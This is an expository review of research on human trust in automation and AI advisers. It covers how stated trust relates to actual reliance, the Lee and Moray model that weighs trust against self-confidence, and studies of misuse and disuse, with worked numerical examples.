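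A heavy workload can lead an operator to use automation she doubts, which may be why the aviators accepted more prompts when they felt overloaded. Patton argues that such an operator would be under extra stress and would keep checking the automation, which would hurt her other work. Her log would look the same as the log of a colleague who was happy to hand over the task.

When almost everybody uses the automation, there are few differences in use for trust ratings to predict. The aviators handed resource management to the automation in 59 of 68 trials, so a lack of trust could have stopped them in at most nine. When managers make automation compulsory, as they did on the Washington trains, operators have no choice for ratings to predict.

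Patton also describes evidence that people are reluctant to switch, as Lee and Moray suspected. People who could choose between several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In another study, participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than novices, partly because switching took them less thought.

### Differences between people and changes across conditions

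Patton's 25 correlations compare people with each other, so they do not show whether a person uses a machine more when her trust in it rises. The table below gives invented figures for three operators who each work with two alarms, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%, and rate their trust in each from 1 to 7.

| | Trust, 60% alarm | Use, 60% alarm | Trust, 90% alarm | Use, 90% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
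| Mara | 3 | 55% | 5 | 75% |
| Joel | 4 | 40% | 6 | 60% |
| Priya | 5 | 55% | 7 | 75% |

For each alarm, the correlation between trust and use across the three operators is zero, but each operator trusts the better alarm more and uses it more. This could easily happen with real people, because one person's rating of 5 may mean the same as another's 3, and because operators differ in skill and in how much other work they have.

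Real experiments show the same pattern when reliability varies. Patton found six papers that manipulated reliability, and in them both trust and use consistently rose with it. Too few of the papers reported the figures needed to calculate a correlation. Patton and Wickens add that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use, so even in these experiments a researcher could not convert one measure into the other.

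The results for workload are less consistent. In one of Patton's studies, a heavier load went with more trust and more compliance but less reliance on silence. In another, it changed neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less. In a third, people both trusted the automation less and looked less, whereas the correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring would suggest that they would look more. They may not have had time to.

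Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found an exception to the pattern for reliability. They analysed data from 80 online workers who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's answer, and then answered again. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the workers and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. The workers rated their trust every ten trials. Their ratings barely changed, but the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer drifted up in the group whose aid improved and down in the group whose aid got worse. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant by itself.

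Holland and colleagues conclude that use can change independently of trust, and their measure of use may explain how. When the aid is always right, people disagree with it only when they are wrong, and they were probably unsure of many of those answers. When it is right half the time, people are right and fairly confident in many of the disagreements. People would therefore switch to the aid's answer more often with the better aid, even if their opinion of it never changed.

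Pooling several conditions can also create a correlation that does not exist within any of them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI system that gave different groups different kinds of explanation, or none. Across all participants, trust and agreement with the AI correlated at .43, and the researchers concluded that more trusting people were more likely to follow its advice. But within the three groups the correlations were −.35, −.17 and −.35, so the more trusting members of each group tended to agree slightly less. If the overall figure pools these groups, it is positive only because the groups with higher average trust also agreed more.

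### Noise, narrow ranges and bad timing

A defender of trust ratings could blame the weak correlation on poor measurement. Noise in either measure hides part of a true relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the ratings × consistency of the use measure)

A measure's consistency runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If the measures of trust and use both have a consistency of .8, an observed correlation of .15 implies a true correlation of about .19. For a true correlation of .5 to appear as .15, both measures would have to be 70% noise. This seems unlikely for a 12-item questionnaire, but less unlikely for a single question or a few minutes of logged behaviour.

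A narrow range of trust weakens the correlation more than noise does. People who meet the same aid after the same instructions may all trust it about equally, which leaves little variation in trust to predict differences in use. If the true correlation is .40 and a sample's trust ratings are only half as spread out as those of people in general, the sample's correlation will be about .21. Noise at the level above would reduce it further, to .17. Patton's review did not correct for either problem, so a moderate link is still possible. A narrow range probably doesn't explain the aviators' result, since their ratings had a standard deviation of about 10 points on a scale from 12 to 84.

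The third objection is that trust changes as people see a machine succeed and fail, so a rating at the end of a session may reveal little about what someone thought when she made a particular decision. The rating may even be a result of using the machine. Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation makes people trust it more, because they want to trust what they depend on. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people who thought well of a face-recognition aid gained more from using it, but noted that they were asked only at the end, when the experience might have influenced their answers. The Army aviators also rated each trial after finishing it.

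*Adjust for Trust* addressed this objection by asking for a trust rating from 0 to 10 after every problem and comparing it with what the person did on the next one. Sixty online workers answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms, each doing 30 problems with a simulated AI adviser. The researchers took the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, grouped them by the latest trust rating, and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer in each group. The correlations between trust rating and switching rate were between .80 and .95.

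These figures are not comparable with Patton's .15 because each relates group averages, and averaging removes the differences between people and between problems that make single decisions hard to predict. The percentages give a better idea of the effect. Doctors rejected correct AI diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. This substantial difference suggests that timing matters. However, generally distrustful people account for most of the low-trust cases, so the analysis does not separate doctors whose trust has just dropped from those who never had much.

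The same researchers also tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone. Neither simple rules nor trained models could accurately identify when trust was high or low.

### Whether trust carries the effect of reliability

Trust could strongly affect use and still correlate weakly with it if reliability also affects behaviour in other ways. Researchers test this with mediation analysis. Suppose that replacing a 60% reliable alarm with a 90% reliable one raises the share of alarms people answer by 20 percentage points and their trust rating by 2 points. Suppose also that among people with equally reliable alarms, each extra point of trust is associated with answering 3 percentage points more of the alarms. Trust then accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 20 percentage points, and reliability produces the other 14 in other ways.

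Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, had 44 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Participants rated their trust halfway through the session, before the behaviour the ratings were supposed to explain. Trust accounted for part of reliability's effect on how often people agreed with the system, but none of its effect on how fast they reacted. It also did not explain why people responded differently to systems prone to false alarms and systems prone to misses. Chancey's thesis on the same experiment mentions several earlier studies that took ratings beforehand and found no mediation.

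In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) proposed that an alarm system's errors affect its use through trust only if the person faces a noticeable choice and has something at risk. In a second experiment, with 88 people, false alarms reduced compliance, partly through trust. Misses reduced reliance on silence, but there the evidence favoured no role for trust. This makes sense if answering an alarm feels like a decision while carrying on during silence does not. When the researchers split trust into beliefs about the system's performance, process and purpose, false alarms had effects through those beliefs only in the high-risk group.

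If risk matters this much in general, Patton's average may understate the link between trust and use in workplaces where mistakes have serious consequences, since most laboratory participants have little to lose. But mediation analysis also has a weakness, because experimenters control how reliable the alarm is but not how much people trust it. Something else that reliability changes, such as how tiring the alarm is to work with, could affect both the trust ratings and the behaviour.

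### Is use a kind of trust?

Researchers also disagree about whether to call the behaviour trust. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, distinguishes "perceived trust", which people report on a questionnaire, from "demonstrated trust", which they show by relying on a machine. He recommends blind delegation, in which people hand over a decision without seeing the machine's answer. They must first get to know the machine and understand that they have something to lose. Miller argues that trust requires accepting a risk, which people don't do by filling in a questionnaire. He still recommends using both measures, with good and bad machines, because an explanation has failed if it makes people trust a bad machine more.

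Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, treat how far people move towards a machine's advice as trust. They point out that a radiographer's diagnosis matters more than what the radiographer says about the aid. That is a good reason to study behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is trust. Most of their 89 participants seemed to average their own estimate with the machine's, which people may do out of habit as well as trust.

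Scharowski and colleagues would use "reliance" for the behaviour and "trust" only for the attitude. They compare two experiments on whether showing people how an AI system works increases trust. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the researchers defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the system, and it rose. In the other, on university admissions, the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire, and it did not change. The results appear to conflict only because both teams called what they measured "trust".

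Researchers still don't label stated trust consistently. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of .43 between "subjective trust" and agreement with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures but uses the label "subjective reliance", although they come from what people reported, not from what they did.

The Army study shows the problem with counting use as trust. Ranes and colleagues call use "behavioral" trust, so their main result, that stated trust did not predict use, becomes a finding that trust does not predict trust. They then recommend measuring trust through behaviour, although they had just found that the behaviour depended on workload and on the task. The aviators delegated resource management more than twice as often as communications. People can trust a machine with one task and not another, as Miller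 could point out, so the aviators may have trusted the automation less with communications. They may also have preferred to talk on the radio themselves, and the record of what they delegated does not show which explanation is right. If researchers call the behaviour reliance instead, they can still ask how much of it is due to trust.

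## Weighing the machine against oneself

In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves, and take manual control when their self-confidence is higher. An operator may leave on a pump controller that she rates 5 out of 10 for trust because she thinks she would do worse by hand, and turn off one that she rates 8 because she thinks she can run the pump better herself. People also tend to stay in the mode they are already in. If this account is right, the weak average correlation between trust and use is less surprising, since trust ratings don't measure self-confidence.

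### Faults in a juice plant

The account grew out of experiments with simulated pasteurisation plants. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises one that Lee and Moray published in 1992. The plant had two pumps and a heater. Participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

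Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with such a plant. Even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. Operators' ratings of their trust and of their confidence in their own manual control together matched how they divided the plant between automatic and manual control. This held under different fault conditions. In the last experiment, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

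Muir and Moray found that trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that didn't affect the performance of the whole system. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. Otherwise, trust changed very little with experience. Operators used the automation they trusted and did the rest by hand.

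They also concluded that trust depends first on faith, meaning an expectation that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen, then on the machine's dependability, and last on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Since one of the original experiments had only six participants, the order in which trust develops remains uncertain.

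### Equations for trust and use

Lee and Moray modelled trust as a time series, in which each value depends partly on the one before. In simplified form:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × current performance − c × fault

Performance is how well the plant did on this trial, and fault is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not. A second equation covers use, the share of the trial that a subsystem spends under automatic control:

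use now = d × previous use + e × (trust now − self-confidence) + personal bias

The bias is a constant for each operator, and it represents a general leaning towards automatic or manual control.

Suppose a = 0.7, b = 0.024 and c = 1.5 in the trust equation, and d = 0.5, e = 0.1 and the bias is 0.2 in the use equation. These numbers do not come from the experiments. An operator has a steady trust of 8 and self-confidence of 6, and she leaves the pump on automatic 80% of the time. Then a fault occurs, and the plant processes only 75% of the juice correctly.

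- Trust: 0.7 × 8 + 0.024 × 75 − 1.5 = 5.9
- Use: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.1 × (5.9 − 6) + 0.2 = 0.59

If the pump then works perfectly and her self-confidence stays at 6, the next few trials look like this:

| Trial | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Fault | 5.9 | −0.1 | 59% |
| One trial later | 6.5 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Two trials later | 7.0 | 1.0 | 57% |
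| Three trials later | 7.3 | 1.3 | 61% |

A single fault lowers trust for several trials, because each value keeps 70% of the last one. Use also carries over, and it reaches its lowest point one trial after the fault, when trust is already recovering. Differences between people matter even more. A second operator with the same ratings but a bias of 0.3 would have had the pump on automatic 100% of the time before the fault.

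Lee reported that a model of this type accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. Not all of this is due to the comparison between trust and self-confidence. An operator who prefers manual control on trial 20 will probably prefer it on trial 21, so previous use and personal bias could explain much of the variance by themselves. However, Lee found that the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they may partly reflect a lasting kind of trust.

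Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled inertia as a threshold instead. Decision field theory is a psychological model in which a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. In their version, the operator has a belief about how capable the automation is, and her trust moves part of the way towards that belief at each step:

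trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief + noise

If s is small, trust changes slowly. Self-confidence follows the same rule but uses the operator's belief about her own ability. She changes to automatic control only when her preference for it passes a threshold, and back to manual only when her preference for manual control is equally strong. Between the thresholds she keeps her current mode, so two people with the same ratings could be using different modes. If the threshold is 1.5 points, the operator in the table would have left the pump on automatic throughout, while a colleague already in manual control with a gap of 1.3 would have stayed in manual.

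Gao and Lee also distinguish automation that people can judge at any time from automation that they can judge only by using it. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even when she isn't relying on it, but people have to use a photocopier's sorting function to find out whether it works. If an operator turns off automation of the second type after a fault, she won't see that an engineer has repaired it. In the model, her belief then drifts back towards her initial opinion, so her trust recovers only as far as that opinion allows.

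### Gains and losses of trust

Yang and colleagues measured how much trust changes after each success and failure. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each made up of a picture they had seen and a new one. Participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

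| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust by almost three times as much as a success raised it. This difference, which researchers often call a negativity bias, may not be a bias, because participants who simply kept a running estimate of the aid's accuracy would have produced much the same pattern. If someone thinks an aid is right 75% of the time, a right answer is 25 points better than she expected and a wrong one is 75 points worse, so a wrong answer should change her estimate three times as much. The comparison is rough because trust ratings are not estimates of accuracy.

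Based on these averages, trust would hold steady if the aid were right about 73% of the time. This roughly fits the ratings after the last trial, which averaged 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

Trust also depended on the final outcome, which is harder to justify. When the aid gave wrong advice to someone whose first answer was right, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 points if they did not, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. When the advice was right, the outcome made no significant difference to trust.

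Right advice raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Yang and colleagues treat this as another bias, in which people judge the aid by contrast with themselves. But it could be sensible, since recognising a picture the participant got wrong shows more skill than recognising an easy one. Wrong advice also seemed to lower trust more when the participant had been right, though this difference was only marginally significant.

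Yang and colleagues conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent. This complicates subtracting one from the other, because a single event can change both. An operator who solves a problem that the automation got wrong has reason to trust the automation less and herself more.

### Recovering from a poor start

In the time-series model, trust always recovers if the machine performs well for long enough. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested what happens when an aid improves in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), using the same kind of colour-judging task as Holland and colleagues. Trust began high and then declined when the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, but it also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust rose as the aid improved from 70% to 100%.

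An aid that chooses between two colours and is right half the time does no better than chance. People who expected more would have been disappointed at once, and the early errors seem to have outweighed the later improvement. Lack of information can't explain this as it could for the photocopier, because the aid made a recommendation whether or not people followed it. Part of the explanation may be that people judged the aid on its whole record. If its reliability rose steadily from 50% to 100%, it would have been right 75% of the time overall, even though it was making almost no mistakes by the end. Someone who gave every trial equal weight would then trust it too little. But the overall record would still have improved over time, so this explains slow recovery of trust better than it explains a decline.

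Rittenberg and colleagues also found that reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in themselves. This makes sense, because people who are sure of the answer can see when the aid is wrong. Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that users start working with automation only once it is reliable enough.

### Harder tasks and falling self-confidence

If people compare the machine with themselves, they should use it more when the task is harder, provided they notice that they are doing worse. Earlier experiments found no effect of difficulty on the choice to turn automation on, but Patton points out that some had very few participants or varied many things at once. Patton's dissertation describes three experiments that address this.

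In the first, about 150 undergraduates ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up while also matching four-letter package codes. An optional alert signaled when to dispatch a truck, and was right on 13 of 15 trials. Patton made the matching task harder by using letters that looked alike. After working with and without the alert, the students chose whether to use it for another block of trials.

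The harder version reduced accuracy in matching packages from 93% to 81% and in dispatching trucks from 63% to 57%. But students chose the alert about as often in both versions (60% and 55%, a difference that was not significant). Their self-confidence also hardly changed, averaging 6.6 out of 10 in the easy version and 6.3 in the hard one. This is what the account predicts, because the students did worse but felt about as capable, so they had no new reason to want help.

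Students who never chose the alert trusted it less and were more confident in themselves than the others. The gap between the two ratings differed among students who never used the alert, used it once and used it twice. But Patton asked for the ratings after the students had made their choice and finished the block, to avoid prompting them to think about trust beforehand. Some may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just done.

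Two other results fit the account less well. Self-confidence was on average about one point higher than trust, yet more than half of the choices were for the alert. The tipping point was therefore probably not a difference of zero, perhaps because a 6 for trust in an alert doesn't mean the same as a 6 for confidence in oneself. Students who had first done the task by hand also chose the alert more often than those who had started with the alert, although the gap between self-confidence and trust was the same in both groups. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert more noticeable.

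The second experiment made the automated task itself harder. Fifty online participants moved a ship around a screen and had to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted suspicious ships and raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. In the last eight trials, participants could choose whether to use it. They used it in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% of trials with 20. This difference was statistically significant, but the overall difference across all four numbers of ships was not.

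The aid was less reliable with more ships, highlighting the right one 89% of the time with five ships and 62% with 20. Participants can't have used it more because it had improved, but they may have done so because they were having more difficulty themselves. They did not judge these difficulties well, however. Their use of the aid had no relationship with their accuracy without it (a correlation of .007) and at most a weak relationship with how much it improved their accuracy (.20, not significant).

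In the third experiment, 86 people did the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships and gave ratings after each block in which they could choose the aid.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Used the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use closely followed the gap between trust and self-confidence (trust minus self-confidence), and most of the change in that gap came from self-confidence. Trust rose only from 3.2 with two ships to 3.5 with 28, while self-confidence fell from 3.3 to 2.2. The gap predicted use better than trust did, but only slightly better than self-confidence alone (correlations of .32 for the gap, .12 for trust and −.28 for self-confidence). With two ships, the gap had almost no relationship with use.

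Patton also tried to change how hard 15 ships seemed without changing how hard the task was. Some participants saw 15 ships after seeing two, and others after seeing 28. The two groups rated the difficulty about the same, so this part of the experiment could not separate perceived from actual difficulty. In a statistical model that included all the measures, self-confidence and the number of ships each predicted use, but trust and perceived difficulty did not. The number of ships may have influenced people in a way they did not report, or the ratings may have been too crude to detect it.

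### Problems with subtracting ratings

The difference between a person's trust and self-confidence ratings can be a noisier measure than either rating alone, especially when people who rate one highly also rate the other highly. Suppose that a quarter of the variance in each rating is noise. If the two ratings are uncorrelated, a quarter of the variance in the difference will also be noise. If they correlate at .5, the difference has half as much variance but the same amount of noise, so half of its variance is noise.

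Patton tried to avoid the noise from subtraction by asking people how much they agreed that "the automation is better than me at this task" and that they were better than the automation. The combined answers correlated with use at .24, lower than the .32 for the subtraction, so this noise is probably not the main reason the correlations are low.

### One assistant, several tasks

Unlike a pump controller, which does one job, the same chatbot may be used to correct an essay and then to plan a trip. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order. On each trial, they chose whether to answer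 themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

These two ratings are easier to compare than most ratings of trust and self-confidence, because both are about the chance of getting an answer right. A belief about accuracy is only part of trust as Lee and See define it, but this decision depends mainly on that part.

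Higher belief in the AI predicted more delegation, and higher self-confidence predicted less. In the model that included both ratings, their coefficients on the log-odds scale were 1.92 and −1.54. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, a 10-point rise in belief in the AI increases that chance to about 55%, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence reduces it to about 46%. If both rise by 10 points, the changes nearly cancel out and the chance is about 51%.

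The account requires the effects of belief in the AI and self-confidence to cancel out. Biswas and colleagues emphasise that belief in the AI had the stronger effect. They also suggest in their introduction that self-confidence stopped mattering once they took belief into account, but their results show that it still mattered. The difference in size between the two coefficients is small compared with the uncertainty in each, so the data are compatible with people weighing the AI and themselves equally.

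The beliefs themselves changed slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If n is the strength of a person's initial belief, expressed as a number of imagined earlier trials, then after trial t the belief should change by

(outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone whose initial belief of 60 is worth nine trials should raise it by 4 points after one right answer (40 divided by 10). People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required.

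The researchers inferred the strength of each initial belief from participants' estimates of how their opinion would change if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. If people exaggerate how much one answer would sway them, the changes the rule requires will be too large, and ordinary caution will look like a failure to learn. Many of the estimates were also unusable. The strictest analysis covered 3,430 updates out of 7,200 trials, although looser criteria gave similar results.

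Biswas and colleagues also found that opinions of the AI carried over from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points of belief in the AI at the end of one task went with 3 to 4 more points at the start of the next. This is probably partly because some people are more optimistic about AI than others, whatever the task. The relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each person only with herself, but that was a weak test because each person moved to a new task only twice.

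The random order of the tasks gives better evidence. Experience carried over slightly, as people who had just worked with the AI on a task where it was more accurate started the next task with higher expectations. Each additional 10 points of accuracy raised expectations by about 0.9 points, so having just done the picture questions (90%) rather than the grammar task (30%) would raise them by about 5 points. Muir and Moray similarly found that distrust spread between two functions of the same component, although here both good and bad impressions could spread.

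### Where the comparison fails

Whether people use automation clearly does not depend only on whether they trust it more than themselves. Patton cites a 2019 experiment by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves still did not do the whole task by hand. The experiment also found that trust mattered for following the automation and self-confidence did not. But the automation was always present, and people may compare it with themselves more deliberately when they have to turn it on.

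Inertia is strongest in manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that just before severe accidents, very few operators of the pasteurisation plant switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. Operators continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure, yet they did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. Effort can't explain the difference, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command.

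A single threshold for switching in either direction does not predict this, so a model would need a higher threshold for giving up manual control than for taking it. Operators may also have felt responsible for a problem that developed while they were in control, or wrongly expected the automation to cope no better than they could. The record of their switches is not enough to distinguish between these reasons.

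Inertia and personal bias also help to explain why Lee could account for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use, while Patton's gap between trust and self-confidence accounts for about 10% (.32 squared). Lee modeled each operator's habits and followed the same people over many trials, whereas Patton tried to predict use from ratings alone. Knowing only that someone's trust is two points higher than her self-confidence is little help in predicting what she will do.

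People may also want automation for reasons unrelated to who would do the task better. Patton gives the example of drivers who turn on a car's automation so they can eat breakfast on the way to work. Even so, they may be certain they drive better than the car.

Someone who followed the rule exactly could still make poor choices, because the rule compares two opinions, trust in the machine and confidence in oneself, and either can be wrong. In Patton's third experiment, self-confidence correlated with people's actual unaided accuracy at .34, so many people misjudged how well they were doing. An operator who overestimates her own ability by more than she overestimates the machine's may choose manual control even when the machine would do better.

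## Choosing the worse option: misuse, disuse and their causes

Comparing trust with self-confidence assumes that the operator knows she has a choice. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, by Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce, lists three causes of misuse and disuse, the first of which is not knowing this. In a recognition error, the operator does not notice that both an automated and a manual option are available. In an appraisal error, she misjudges which option is better. In an intent error, she knowingly chooses the worse option. The 2002 chapter calls intent errors "action errors", a name the researchers later changed.

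Suppose a pump controller holds the right flow 90% of the time and the operator manages 80% by hand. She may run the pump by hand because nobody told her about the automatic mode (recognition), because she thinks she manages 95% (appraisal), or because she knows both figures and dislikes handing over the pump (intent). The log shows manual control in every case, so a researcher can separate the causes only by finding out what she believes or by telling her the figures before she chooses. The causes need different remedies. Showing her the controller's record would correct a mistaken belief, but she would learn nothing from it if she already knew the figures.

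### Looking for soldiers

Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. Roughly half showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. Each photograph appeared for about three quarters of a second, and the student then decided whether a soldier was there.

In one experiment, students saw the output of an automated "contrast detector" before they answered. It showed either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students had as long as they liked to decide, and then rated their confidence.

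The researchers calculated two conditional error rates from the answers and ratings. The probability that a person erred was .27 when the aid was wrong, their measure of misuse, and .13 when the aid was right, their measure of disuse. They concluded that people who get advice first are more prone to misuse than to disuse, however reliable the aid is.

The two rates alone do not support that conclusion, because the aid is wrong less often than it is right. The table applies them to 200 slides as ordinary error rates, on the assumption that they were the same for all three detectors.

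| Detector's accuracy | Errors when it was wrong | Errors when it was right | Total | Errors if the student had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 | 80 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 20 |

On these assumptions, students using the best detector would have made more than four times as many errors by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice, and would have done better to follow the detector every time. Misuse would cause more errors than disuse only if the detector were right less than about 68% of the time.

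Like the agreement fraction, the rates count answers that people would have given without the aid. A student who never looked at the detector and misjudged 20% of all slides would score .20 on both measures and appear to both misuse and disuse it. If 20% was the true unaided error rate, wrong advice raised it by 7 points and right advice lowered it by 7, so the two kinds of advice influenced the students equally.

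The detector may also have failed on the harder slides. It looked for contrasts that suggested a person, so both it and the student could miss a well-camouflaged soldier. If students would have misjudged 27% of those slides without the detector, the wrong advice did no harm. Ruling this out requires a control group or a score that accounts for each person's unaided answer.

### Choosing whose answers count

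In a second set of experiments, students gave their answer and their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the detector had each made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues in 1999, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

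Students lost little money by choosing their own answers over the detector's. A student who got 40 of 200 answers wrong could expect to earn $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from those of a detector that got 20 wrong.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of experiments to timing, since students misused the aid when its verdict came first and disused it when the verdict came afterwards. They call this evidence indirect, which is fair because the experiments differed in more than timing. In one set, students made 200 separate decisions and could follow the aid on some slides but not others. In the other, they made a single all-or-nothing choice about whose work would earn the money.

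The experimenters also asked the students to explain their choice in writing. In one experiment, 23% of participants wrote that they did not trust the detector as much as themselves. For those who had seen that they scored worse than the detector, this looks like an appraisal error that persisted despite the evidence, perhaps because they blamed their score on bad luck. Others cited fairness, and one student said that being paid for her own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Nine of 54 students with an automated aid cited fairness, as did 24 of 55 whose aid was another person.

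Disuse fell in a later experiment when Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce gave students more feedback, showing them the detector's superior performance after each slide, after all 200 slides, or both. Dzindolet and colleagues think that people overrate their own ability and that accurate feedback corrects this. A running record probably persuades better than a final count, because students see the detector get right the slides they got wrong.

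Feedback can do little about intent errors, because the person already knows which option is better. So in 2007, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tested feedback alongside scenario training, a second remedy aimed at intent errors.

In 2009, Beck and colleagues studied whether rivalry with the machine causes intent errors. They named the effect after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Participants learned how many errors each option had produced in a target-detection task. Some then chose between their own performance and the machine's, and others between another person's performance and the machine's. Those who could rely on themselves disused the machine more and misused it less. Both groups knew the scores, so misjudging them is unlikely to explain the difference. People seem to have been reluctant to give up their own work, rather than human work in general.

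Cornelius (2015), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, gave some participants advice from a machine that was never wrong. The task simulated a soldier's decision whether to fire, and a correct decision earned 0, 3 or 6 credit points. Participants with the machine made fewer errors than those without it. They were also faster when they decided correctly, but slower when they decided wrongly.

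Cornelius attributes the speed to quick, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1, as opposed to slow deliberation (System 2). The slow errors suggest that people who went against the machine were not being careless. They may have talked themselves out of advice they knew to be good, which is an intent error, or doubted that any machine was perfect, which is an appraisal error. The number of points made no significant difference to anything Cornelius measured.

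### When the worse option is not a mistake

The definition of an intent error assumes that the person has a particular goal. The student who gave up an expected 50 cents to be paid for her own work chose the worse option for earning coupons, but she may also have wanted to feel that she had earned them. If she knew how much she was giving up and thought that feeling was worth it, she made no mistake.

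People's explanations are not conclusive evidence of what they value, though. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that self-reliance gives people an illusion of control, citing the psychologist Ellen Langer's research on the illogical things people do to feel in charge. In one of their experiments, the detector and the student had made about the same number of errors, and 71% of students justified relying on themselves by pointing out that they would earn no more by relying on the detector. That is equally a reason for relying on the detector, so something else must have influenced their choice. A liking for control could have done so without reducing their earnings. This preference becomes a problem when the detector is much better and the person would be embarrassed to admit it.

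It also matters who bears the loss. The students risked their own coupons, but when a radiologist knows that an aid reads scans better than she does and overrules it out of pride, her patients bear the loss.

Skill and responsibility are harder cases because the option that is worse now may be better in the long run. An operator who runs the pump by hand once a week will spoil some juice, but she will be able to take over when the controller breaks down. *Beyond AI advice* describes a paradox in having people approve an AI system's recommendations, which leaves the final decision to a person but may weaken the skill needed to make it well.

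The same researchers point out that the law can hold a human expert to account, but not an algorithm. This explains why a doctor may insist on deciding for herself, but it does not give her a reason to reject the better source of advice, since she is accountable for the outcome whichever source she follows.

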